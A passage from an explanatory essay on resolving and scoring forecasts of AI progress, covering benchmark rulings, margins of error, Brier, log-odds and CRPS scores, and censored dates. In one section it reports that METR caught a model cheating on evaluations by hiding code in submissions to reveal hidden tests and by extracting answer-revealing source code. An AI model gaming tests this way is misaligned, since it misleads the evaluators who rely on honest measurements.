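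The date also needs a rule, because it could refer to the model's release, the test run or the score's publication. The score may also be corrected after any of these dates. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted several scores. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, which added about 4 percentage points to its score on the set of 48 problems. One solution is to set a second date, perhaps 90 days after the deadline, and count any correction that the source publishes by then.

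Finally, the writer should say what happens if the test changes or disappears. The best option is usually to keep using the old version, provided that somebody still has the problems and is willing to run them. Otherwise the question can move to a successor by a conversion written in advance, or go to a panel of judges. Annulling it looks neutral but often isn't. Retired tests are often ones that AI has mastered, so annulment removes questions that were heading for a yes and flatters forecasters who expected little progress. (A milestone that has simply not arrived by the deadline is no reason to annul anything.)

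The question might then read: "By June 30, 2026, will Epoch AI have published a score of at least 85% for any AI system on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, from a run by Epoch under its default settings at the time? Corrections published by September 28 count. If Epoch replaces the problems, the newest version decides." A forecaster might prefer to use the original problems, but everyone would be forecasting the same thing.

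### When a measurement is in dispute

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people take over it, that a model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

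| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

A question about whether METR would put this model's horizon at 24 hours or more therefore resolves as no under the standard rule and as yes under the others. Naming the standard rule beforehand formally settles the answer, but the interval for 11.3 hours includes 24, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A judge could reasonably hold that METR never measured the horizon, so question writers should also specify whether a figure counts when its publisher does not consider it robust.

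The figures are unstable partly because the test has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the tasks that mattered most.

METR has also changed the test. Version 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as the blog post *METR Time Horizons* explains. Costa compared the log horizons of seven systems measured on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and an eightfold increase to about a twelvefold one. Given the interval, that eightfold increase could correspond to anything from an 8-fold to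 an 18-fold one, so seven systems are too few for a reliable conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems.

A forecaster who predicted growth on the old version could thus appear too cautious because METR changed the measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the problem recurred in November 2026, when METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

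The comparison of versions is part of a wider audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, up to August 12, 2026. Costa assembled records on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. The 35 systems with open weights, which anyone could download and run, all had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A question such as "Will a model trained with less than a given amount of computing power reach a time horizon of 8 hours?" may therefore be precise but impossible to resolve, much like the 1967 population forecast.

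Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's method has a bias, most of the 71 results share it, much as polls of one election share an error, so the 52 results are not 52 independent checks. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems partly to relate compute to capability, so the 73% partly reflects that aim. A different sample might give a much lower figure, though it would be harder to attribute the near-total lack of overlap between compute estimates and METR horizons to his choice of systems.

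### Where a sampling margin belongs

A sampling margin does have a place in the measured outcome, because the items in a test often stand for a wider set of tasks, as the respondents in a poll stand for voters. If a system solves 80% of 500 items, the margin on its success rate across the wider set is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points either way. This assumes that the items resemble a random draw from the wider set. Test authors rarely draw items at random, and problems on the same topic or by the same writer tend to be easy or hard together, which usually makes the true margin larger.

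The sampling margin applies when the milestone is the ability to solve 80% of problems of that kind, so a measured 81% does not settle the question. If the milestone is instead a score of 80% on those particular 500 items, the items are the whole population, and the score can vary only between runs.

Published margins of error need checking, because many give one standard error instead of a 95% range. Epoch listed Gemini 3 Pro at 38% ± 3 on 290 FrontierMath problems and at 19% ± 6 on the 48 in Tier 4. The formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 2.9 and 5.7 points, which round to Epoch's margins, so the 95% margins would be about 6 and 11 points.

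A margin of error on the outcome can make it unclear which forecaster was closer. Suppose one predicted 79% and another 82%, and the system solves 80% of the 500 items. The first forecaster is closer on those items, but the second would be closer on the wider set if the success rate there were above 80.5%. With a standard error of 1.8 points, there is roughly a 40% chance of that.

### Scoring under more than one ruling

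When a ruling is disputable, the analyst can score every forecaster under each outcome a reasonable judge might choose. Suppose Ana gave a probability of 20% on the question about a 24-hour horizon and Ben gave 70%.

| Ruling | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 hours | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 24 hours or more | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Ana is far ahead under one ruling and far behind under the other. Over a longer set of questions, whether a disputed ruling matters depends on how much it changes the gap between the forecasters' total scores. For a forecast of p, the Brier score under no minus the score under yes is 2p − 1, so reversing a ruling changes the gap between two forecasters by twice the difference between their probabilities, which here is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

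If Ana leads by 0.6 over 20 questions, reversing this one ruling puts Ben ahead by 0.4. If she leads by more than 1, she stays ahead either way. With several disputed questions, the analyst adds up how far each reversal would move the lead. If Ana's lead is larger than that sum, she stays ahead under every combination of rulings. The analyst should publish the scores under the rules written beforehand, then the scores under the alternatives, and state whether the ranking changed.

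The list of alternative rulings should include only defensible ones, or a losing forecaster will always find one that favors their forecast. For example, counting exploits as successes would be hard to defend in a question about whether AI can do long tasks, even though METR reports the resulting figure. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should draw up the list.

A LessWrong user's reanalysis of METR's measure gives some idea of how wide the range should be. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although he could not test whether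 METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

If horizons double every four months, the same uncertainty, a factor of 2.3, amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months. As long as the trend holds, the error therefore matters less than its size suggests for a question about the date on which the horizon passes 24 hours. It can still reverse the answer to a question about whether the horizon has passed 24 hours by a particular day.

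### Feasible or publicly achieved

AI Impacts asks its respondents when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible. Feasibility is hard to score because a milestone can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it publicly. A public demonstration by the end of 2030 would prove a forecast of "feasible by 2030" right, but without one, hardly anybody could show at that point that the forecast was wrong.

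Companies can get results from their models that the public cannot. OpenAI announced o3-mini with two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's own run gave 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch was fairly sure that no publicly accessible method could get the higher score from the model, so 25% was apparently feasible at that point for OpenAI but not for anyone outside it.

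Unreleased models can also affect measured trends. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's use of data on unreleased models. The difference is small beside the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but a question with a threshold of 1.8 would resolve differently under the two estimates.

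Whether a model has achieved a milestone can depend on the conditions of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI can carry out cyberattacks, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. But the institute tested the model without the safeguards in its public version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* adds that a technical error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended.

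Most judges would probably say that the institute's prediction failed, and its chief executive told the Guardian that he had expected the test to last much longer. A strict judge could ask for a new run because of the access error. These 12 attempts would not resolve a question about what a member of the public could do with the released model.

The safest milestone is one that a named outside evaluator reports by a given date, with the qualifying version of the model specified. A writer who wants to know about feasibility can add a second question to be resolved much later, once company records and later disclosures have had time to come out.

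### Who makes the ruling

Some milestones are hard to word precisely, such as AI doing the work of a good research assistant. Muehlhauser notes that human judges can make almost any imprecise forecast scoreable, but that this is often too expensive. If the organiser can afford judges, they should be appointed before the forecasts come due, rule separately, and not know who predicted what. A split panel is also useful, because the organiser can use the minority's ruling to calculate an alternative score.

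Language models could make rulings much cheaper. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had a system of AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them by searching the web. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro ruled on each question, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, was used when they disagreed. An experienced forecaster checked a random 100 of the rulings and found four mistakes. Two reversed yes and no, and in the other two the system should have annulled the question. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

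Mistakes at this rate can matter when forecasters' scores are close. If 2% of rulings are wrong, even a forecaster who was certain and right every time would have an average Brier score of 0.02. The two best forecasting models in the study scored 0.134 and 0.149, a gap of 0.015. However, wrong rulings affect both models, and they change the gap only on questions where the models gave different probabilities.

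The error rate may well be higher for AI milestones. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, the company that built the system, and they kept only questions that an AI checker rated as almost certain to be resolvable. Most of the questions were about politics, economics and the news, with deadlines less than three months away. Resolving these questions is unlike ruling on whether an exploit counts as a solution. The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions by themselves. They also tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source, which is worrying when a company's announcement and an independent test give different scores.

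The agents also shared some errors, so extra copies of one model are a poor substitute for independent judges. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 or more.

Careful human rulings took 13 minutes each, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. The three agents disagreed on 131, which one person could settle in about 28 hours. Someone would still have to check a random sample of the unanimous rulings, because all three agents could be wrong.

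## Scoring a predicted value on a fixed date

Once a judge has ruled on the outcome, the error in a forecast for a fixed date is the difference between the predicted and actual values, as it is for a poll. Scoring is harder when an analyst wants to average errors from several questions or give forecasters credit for accurately estimating their own uncertainty.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, asked people to predict eight indicators of AI progress for the end of 2025. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, according to Epoch AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were volunteers with a strong interest in the subject, so a sampling margin on their median would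 mean little.

Four of the questions asked for the best score, in percent, that any AI system would reach on a particular test. The tests were FrontierMath; SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems from real software projects; Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions; and OSWorld, which has everyday computer jobs such as updating a spreadsheet. Two of the starting scores below are from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

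| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 35 | 62 | 82 | −20.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 |

The average absolute error is (7.1 + 20.0 + 12.6 + 0.7)/4, or 10.1 points. The average signed error is −6.6 points, so the respondents underestimated progress on average.

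An election poll that missed by 10 points would be a scandal, but vote shares don't move by 48 points in a year, as the OSWorld score did. Someone who had predicted no change from the starting scores would have been off by 30.3 points on average. The median forecast's error was 0.33 times as large, so the respondents removed two-thirds of the error that a forecaster could have made with no thought at all. (A forecast that continues the existing trend is usually harder to beat.)

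These figures depend on the kind of rulings that any benchmark question needs. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the average error from 8.5 to 10.1 points. The starting scores are also open to challenge. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench because it was the best of five attempts, and the best score that met their rules in December 2024 was about 62%. They also learned later that a US government institute had already measured 45% on Cybench. Using 62% and 45% as the starting scores changes the no-change error only slightly, to 30.2 points, but only because the two corrections nearly cancel.

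On a single question, the starting score matters more. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that Lifland co-wrote, predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario's forecast missed by 10.5.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. The combined median forecast of 40% missed the outcome by only 0.7 points, but it lay between two groups of forecasts with much larger errors. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before people heard about o3's reported 24% was about 30 points too low, and o3's score was already above it. The median of the later forecasts was about 10 points too high.

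Some respondents thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, which may partly explain the miss. A low forecast therefore did not always mean that the respondent expected a weak model.

### Points near the top of the scale

A gap of 7 points near 100% is a larger mistake than a gap of 7 points near 50%. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench implied that the best model would fail 12 problems in 100, but it failed 19. If the forecast had been 57% and the outcome 50%, the predicted and actual failures would have been 43 and 50 in 100, which is a much smaller difference in proportion.

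Log-odds error allows for this. Write f for the forecast and y for the outcome, both as proportions. Then

log-odds error = ln[f/(1 − f)] − ln[y/(1 − y)]

This is the same calculation as Martin and colleagues' polling measure A, with problems solved and failed in place of Republican and Democratic votes. For SWE-bench, the forecast odds were 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, and the actual odds were 0.809/0.191, or 4.24. The difference between their natural logarithms is 0.55.

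| Test | Error in points | Log-odds error | Log-odds error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 | +0.55 | −0.51 |
| Cybench | −20.0 | −1.03 | −2.14 |
| OSWorld | −12.6 | −0.57 | −2.10 |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 | −0.03 | −0.78 |

In log-odds, the errors on SWE-bench and OSWorld are about equal, although in points they are 7 and nearly 13. On SWE-bench, the respondents' error is smaller than that of a "no change" forecast in points (7.1 against 9.2) but slightly larger in log-odds (0.55 against 0.51). If the starting score is 62%, the respondents do better on both scales. An analyst who picks the scale after seeing the outcomes can therefore sometimes choose which forecast scores better, so the scale should be part of the question.

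Log-odds also let an analyst convert an error into time when a test's scores follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. This works because on the logistic, the standard S-curve, log-odds rise by the same amount every year. OSWorld's log-odds rose by 2.10 during 2025, and at that pace an error of 0.57 equals about three months of progress. The similar error on SWE-bench equals about seven months if progress started from 62%, and thirteen if it started from 71.7%.

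The formula assumes that a perfect score is possible. If some problems are faulty, the real ceiling is lower, and the formula understates the errors of forecasts near it. The models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench had together solved only 87% of the problems. If the ceiling were 90%, the odds of 88% would be 88/2 instead of 88/12, and the log-odds error would nearly triple, to 1.60. A forecast of 100% has an infinite error under any ceiling, as it would under the log score, so the organiser has to cap forecasts at a value such as 99%.

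### Errors in different units

Two more of the survey's questions cannot be included in the average. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, uses a scale on which 1 is the level of a reference solution by a human engineer. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Including this error of 0.03 with those of the other four tests would lower the average to 8.1 points. If the scale were multiplied by 100, the same forecast would have an error of 3 points and the average would be 8.7.

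For another question, forecasters predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The error is 14.4 in billions of dollars or 14,400 in millions, and neither can be compared with an error in percentage points.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, log error is the natural choice:

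log error = ln(f/y)

The log error here is ln(16/30.4), or −0.64, which means the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The unit cancels, so billions and millions give the same answer. Forecasts of half and double the outcome also get errors of the same size. In dollars, by contrast, a forecast too high by a factor of 1.9 would have missed by $27 billion, nearly twice as much as this forecast did.

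Log errors also add, so a miss can be divided among its causes. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and revenue then grew 4.75-fold. If respondents reached $16 billion by multiplying $4.7 billion by 3.4, the outdated starting figure contributes ln(6.4/4.7), or 0.31, to the error, and the underestimate of growth contributes ln(4.75/3.4), or 0.33. On this reckoning, nearly half of the survey's most striking miss came from old information. Epoch AI is less inclined to blame the starting figure, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

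Log and log-odds errors are both unitless, but they are not comparable with each other, so a log error of 0.64 on revenue is not "worse" than a log-odds error of 0.55 on a test. The safest summary reports each kind of quantity separately. If a single figure is necessary, the analyst can divide each error by the error of a baseline on the same question. For revenue, a baseline of "no change" from $4.7 billion has a log error of 1.87, so the ratio is 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 for the four tests. This ratio also depends on the scale, and the log scale is more favorable to the revenue forecast than dollars, which give a ratio of 0.56.

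### When the outcome is itself a poll

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. For the survey's last question, AI Digest asked what percentage would give an answer that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology". The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%.

Unlike a test score or a revenue figure, this outcome is an estimate from a random sample of a real population, so it has a sampling margin. AllMind's *US adults are increasingly pessimistic about economy* reports that the December 2025 poll surveyed 1,016 adults, with a margin of 4 points. But that margin is for a share near 50%. Applying it to a 0.625% result would be a mistake, because a 2% forecast would then seem well within the margin.

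The right margin is much narrower. The outcome is an average over the last four monthly polls of 2025, under the rule given in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most*, a prediction-market version of the question. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the total is about 4,000, and the simple formula gives

1.96 × √(0.00625 × 0.99375/4,000) = 0.0024

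or 0.24 points either way. Gallup (2026) includes the effect of weighting in its published margins, which is why it gives 4 points where the simple formula gives 3.1. Widening the result in the same proportion makes it about 0.3 points. The median forecast was 1.4 points too high, more than four times the margin, so the luck of the sample cannot explain the miss.

The margin of error does matter when two forecasts miss by similar amounts. Suppose one forecaster had said 0.4% and another 0.8%. The second is slightly closer to 0.625%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.9%, so nobody can tell which forecast was closer to American opinion.

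Rounding adds about as much doubt. Gallup prints whole percentages, with an asterisk for anything below half a percent, and its table has asterisks for October and November and a 1 for December. Counting three months as 0.5 and one as 1 gives an average of 0.625, but the unrounded figures could have averaged anything from about 0.1% to 0.75%. The forecast of 2% was still too high, since no month had reached that level by September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

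The error of 1.4 points is among the smallest in the survey, but the log-odds error of 1.18 is larger than for any of the four tests because the forecast was more than three times the outcome. When a share is this close to zero, or similarly close to 100%, measuring the error in points makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

### Which single number to state

A forecaster who thinks several values are possible has to report just one, and the best choice depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she thinks a test score will be 20% with probability 0.6 and 80% with probability 0.4, depending on whether a new training method works. Her mean is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%, and her median is 20%.

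| Stated value | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (the mean) | 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 36 = 28.8 | 864 |
| 20 (the median) | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 1,440 |

A forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by stating the median of their probability distribution, and expected squared error by stating the mean. Raising the stated value by one point reduces the absolute error by a point if the outcome is higher and increases it by a point if the outcome is lower. Raising the value therefore lowers the expected absolute error until it reaches the median, because until then more than half of the probability lies above it.

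*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a score rewards reporting the mean only if it belongs to a family called Bregman functions, which includes squared error. A score rewards reporting the median, or any other quantile, only if it is "generalized piecewise linear". Such a score puts the forecast and the outcome on some increasing scale and then measures the gap between them, possibly with different weights for forecasts that are too high and too low. Absolute error, absolute log error and absolute log-odds error all fit this description with equal weights. Forecasters who report their median therefore do best in expectation under all three, so the organiser's choice of scale need not change their answers.

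*Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a scoring method ill-matched to the forecast can rank a skilful forecast below an ignorant forecast of no change. This happens in the example above if the current score is 20%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports the mean has an expected absolute error of 28.8 points, while someone who knows nothing and repeats the current score has an expected error of 24 points.

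The remedy is to specify which statistic forecasters should report, as *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) recommends. AI Digest asked what the best performance would be, and some respondents may well have given a mean or the single most likely value. The survey's "median forecast" is the middle answer among respondents, so it doesn't show which statistic each of them meant.

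### Scoring quantiles and ranges

A median by itself gives no credit for knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Forecasters can express those limits by stating other quantiles, and quantile loss scores them one at a time. For a quantile q with stated probability τ and an outcome y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose Ana put her 90% quantile for Cybench at 75%. The outcome was 82%, so her loss is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If the outcome had been 68%, also 7 points away, her loss would have been only 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, because a 90% quantile should lie above the outcome most of the time. At the 50% quantile the two weights are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

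Many surveys ask for a range instead, such as one that should contain the outcome with probability 80%. The interval score combines the width of the range with a penalty for missing. For a range from l to u that should fail with probability α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range, if it lies outside)

With an 80% range, α is 0.2, and each percentage point by which the result falls outside the range adds a penalty of 10. Ana's range for Cybench runs from 50% to 75%, Ben's from 40% to 90%, and Carl's from 0% to 100%, so the result cannot fall outside Carl's range.

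| Forecaster | Range | Score if the outcome is 82% | Score if the outcome is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 to 75 | 25 + 10 × 7 = 95 | 25 |
| Ben | 40 to 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Carl | 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ana does best if the outcome falls in her range and much worse than Ben if it falls just outside. Carl's range covers every possible outcome, so his score is always its full width. If the ends of a range are the 10% and 90% quantiles, the interval score is ten times the sum of their quantile losses. For Ana, an outcome of 82% gives 10 × (3.2 + 6.3) = 95.

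### The extension of absolute error

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores a complete predictive distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if the outcome y is x or less and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in brackets is the error on a yes-or-no question, "Will the score be x or less?", and its square is the Brier score. The integral adds these up over every threshold.

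For example, the forecaster who expects 20% or 80% has an F of 0.6 at every threshold between 20 and 80. If the outcome is 80, the ideal F at those thresholds is 0, so her CRPS is 0.6² × 60 = 21.6. If the outcome is 20, the ideal F is 1, so her CRPS is 0.4² × 60 = 9.6. Her expected score is 0.6 × 9.6 + 0.4 × 21.6 = 14.4, below the 24 she could expect from stating only her median.

Suppose she puts all her probability on one number. F is then 0 below that number and 1 from there upwards. The squared error is 1 at every threshold between her number and the outcome and 0 everywhere else, so the integral is the distance between the two, which is the absolute error. For the median forecast on Cybench, the CRPS is 20 points. CRPS is the natural extension of the pollster's measure because it is in the same units and can compare someone who gives only a number with someone who gives a full distribution.

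It also rewards an appropriate amount of doubt. The next table takes the survey's medians for Cybench and FrontierMath and puts a normal distribution of various widths around them. (The widest curve gives some probability to impossible scores, which a real forecaster should avoid.)

| Standard deviation | CRPS, Cybench | CRPS, FrontierMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 20.0 | 0.7 | 10.4 |
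| 5 points | 17.2 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| 15 points | 12.8 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 30 points | 12.1 | 7.0 | 9.6 |

A narrow curve scores well on FrontierMath, where the median was almost right, but poorly on Cybench. A standard deviation of 15 points does best across the two. Widening the curve further barely improves the Cybench score and doubles the penalty on FrontierMath.

Few survey respondents will draw a whole curve, but three quantiles are a workable substitute. Twice the average quantile loss approximates the CRPS, and the approximation improves as the forecaster adds evenly spaced quantiles. If Ana's median for Cybench was 62%, her three losses are 3.2, 10 and 6.3, and twice their average is 13.0.

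CRPS also has the units problem, since it is measured in points for a test and in dollars for revenue. As before, scoring the distribution of the logarithm or the log-odds solves it.

### Coverage, and how wide ranges pass

A simpler check on ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the outcome. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well judged, about 80% of them should do so over many questions. This looks like the test in which 95% of polls should fall within their margin of error, and AI Digest's respondents could take it, because the survey let them add an 80% range to each answer. Epoch AI reports the results:

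| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Altogether, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome, which is very close to the target. This doesn't establish that the respondents understood their own uncertainty well, because the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes. If all 111 people who gave a range for revenue had given the same one, coverage on that question would have been either 100% or 0%, however well judged the range was. The 57.7% coverage for revenue therefore shows that the outcome surprised many people at once, but not that their ranges are generally too narrow. Only about a third of those who answered the revenue question gave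 a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

Good coverage does not prove skill, even over many independent questions. Carl's range of 0% to 100% always contains the outcome. A forecaster who wants exactly 80% coverage can give that range on four questions out of five and an absurd one, such as 0% to 1%, on the fifth. These ranges would have perfect coverage but contain no information. Coverage is still worth reporting because it shows whether ranges tend to be too narrow or too wide, but it should be reported with the interval score or the CRPS, both of which penalize wide ranges.

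Overly narrow ranges have been the more serious failure in AI forecasting. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems in mathematics, on which the best AI system had scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, far outside their 90% range, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The median missed by 37.6 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 43.4, so the ratio of the two errors was 0.87.

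The interval score penalizes such failures heavily. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, and each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. An invented range of 5% to 30% would have scored 25 + 20 × 20.3 = 431 on MATH, more than four times the 100 Carl scored by admitting he had no idea. CRPS is milder because it can never exceed the distance from the outcome to the farthest value the forecaster thought possible.

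Two of the four results in Steinhardt's contest fell outside the 90% ranges. If the results had been independent and the ranges well calibrated, the probability of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But all four results depended on the general progress of AI research, so one year of unexpectedly fast progress could have pushed several scores out of range together.

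## Scoring a predicted date when the event may not have happened yet

A predicted date can go without an outcome for decades, unlike a predicted value for a fixed date. Suppose Ana and Ben each predict in 2026 when AI will reach four milestones, and an analyst scores their predictions at the end of 2030. All dates below are year-ends.

| Milestone | Ana's date | Ben's date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
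| First | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Second | 2028 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Third | 2028 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Fourth | 2028 | 2037 | 2040 |

The analyst scores the forecasts at the end of 2030, the cutoff date, whether or not the events have happened. The last two milestones then have censored outcomes, which means the analyst knows only that their dates fall after the cutoff and can't yet calculate the errors in years. Leaving these milestones out reverses the ranking of the two forecasters. Ana's average error is 0.5 years on the two milestones that AI has reached, and Ben's is 1.5. By 2040, when AI has reached all four, Ana's average is 4.75 years and Ben's is still 1.5.

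Leaving out the unreached milestones favours Ana because her large errors are all on slow milestones, which are the ones that haven't arrived by the cutoff. A forecaster who knows the rule can also exploit it. If she thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2029 and will otherwise arrive after 2040, her best answer is 2029, since the analyst will ignore the forecast unless she is right. Anyone scoring AI Impacts' 2016 survey today faces this problem, because AI has reached only some of the survey's milestones.

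### An experiment with a known winner

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested scoring methods on simulated forecasts, so that they knew beforehand who should win. They generated the lifetimes of 10,000 products. Each lifetime is the sum of three random parts, which average three months, two months and one month. Five invented forecasters give a predictive distribution for every product:

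- Lucy knows only how lifetimes vary across all products.
- Muli knows the first part of each product's lifetime.
- Hannah knows the first two parts.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but believes that the last part averages half a month.
- Omar also knows what Hannah knows, but believes that the last part averages three months.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah each make the best possible use of their information. Any sound method should therefore rank Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The scores below are average CRPS values, so lower is better.

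| Products scored | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| Only those that failed by month 4 | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |

Hannah's forecasts score better than Penny's when every product's lifetime is known. But when Taggart and colleagues scored only the roughly 21% of products that fail in the first four months, Penny did better, with 0.237 to Hannah's 0.315. Penny's forecasts are biased towards early failure, so they suit a sample of early failures.

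The difference is statistically significant, and a larger sample would confirm it. Under this method, forecasters get their best expected score by removing all the probability they assign to the time after month 4 and scaling up the rest to 100%. Penny's forecasts are closer to this strategy than Hannah's honest ones.

### Why survival-CRPS also fails

An analyst can include cases where the event has not happened yet and still rank the wrong forecaster first. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) wanted to train models to predict when patients will die. One of their databases had over 3 million patients, but only about 2.6% had a recorded date of death, so they needed a score that could use the other 97%.

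Write F(s) for the probability that the forecaster gives to the event having happened by time s, and τ for the cutoff. Their survival-CRPS is

∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds if the event happened at a time t before the cutoff

∫₀^τ F(s)² ds if it had not happened by the cutoff

The first line is the ordinary CRPS. The second penalizes any probability assigned to dates that have passed without the event. Avati and colleagues described the score as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is not.

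This score is flawed because any probability a forecaster places after the cutoff can only increase the penalty. It adds to the penalty if the event happens before the cutoff, and the second line leaves it out if the event doesn't happen by then. The forecaster therefore does best by moving all of that probability to the cutoff date.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving in exactly 5 years and a 50% chance of arriving in exactly 25, and the cutoff is at 10 years.

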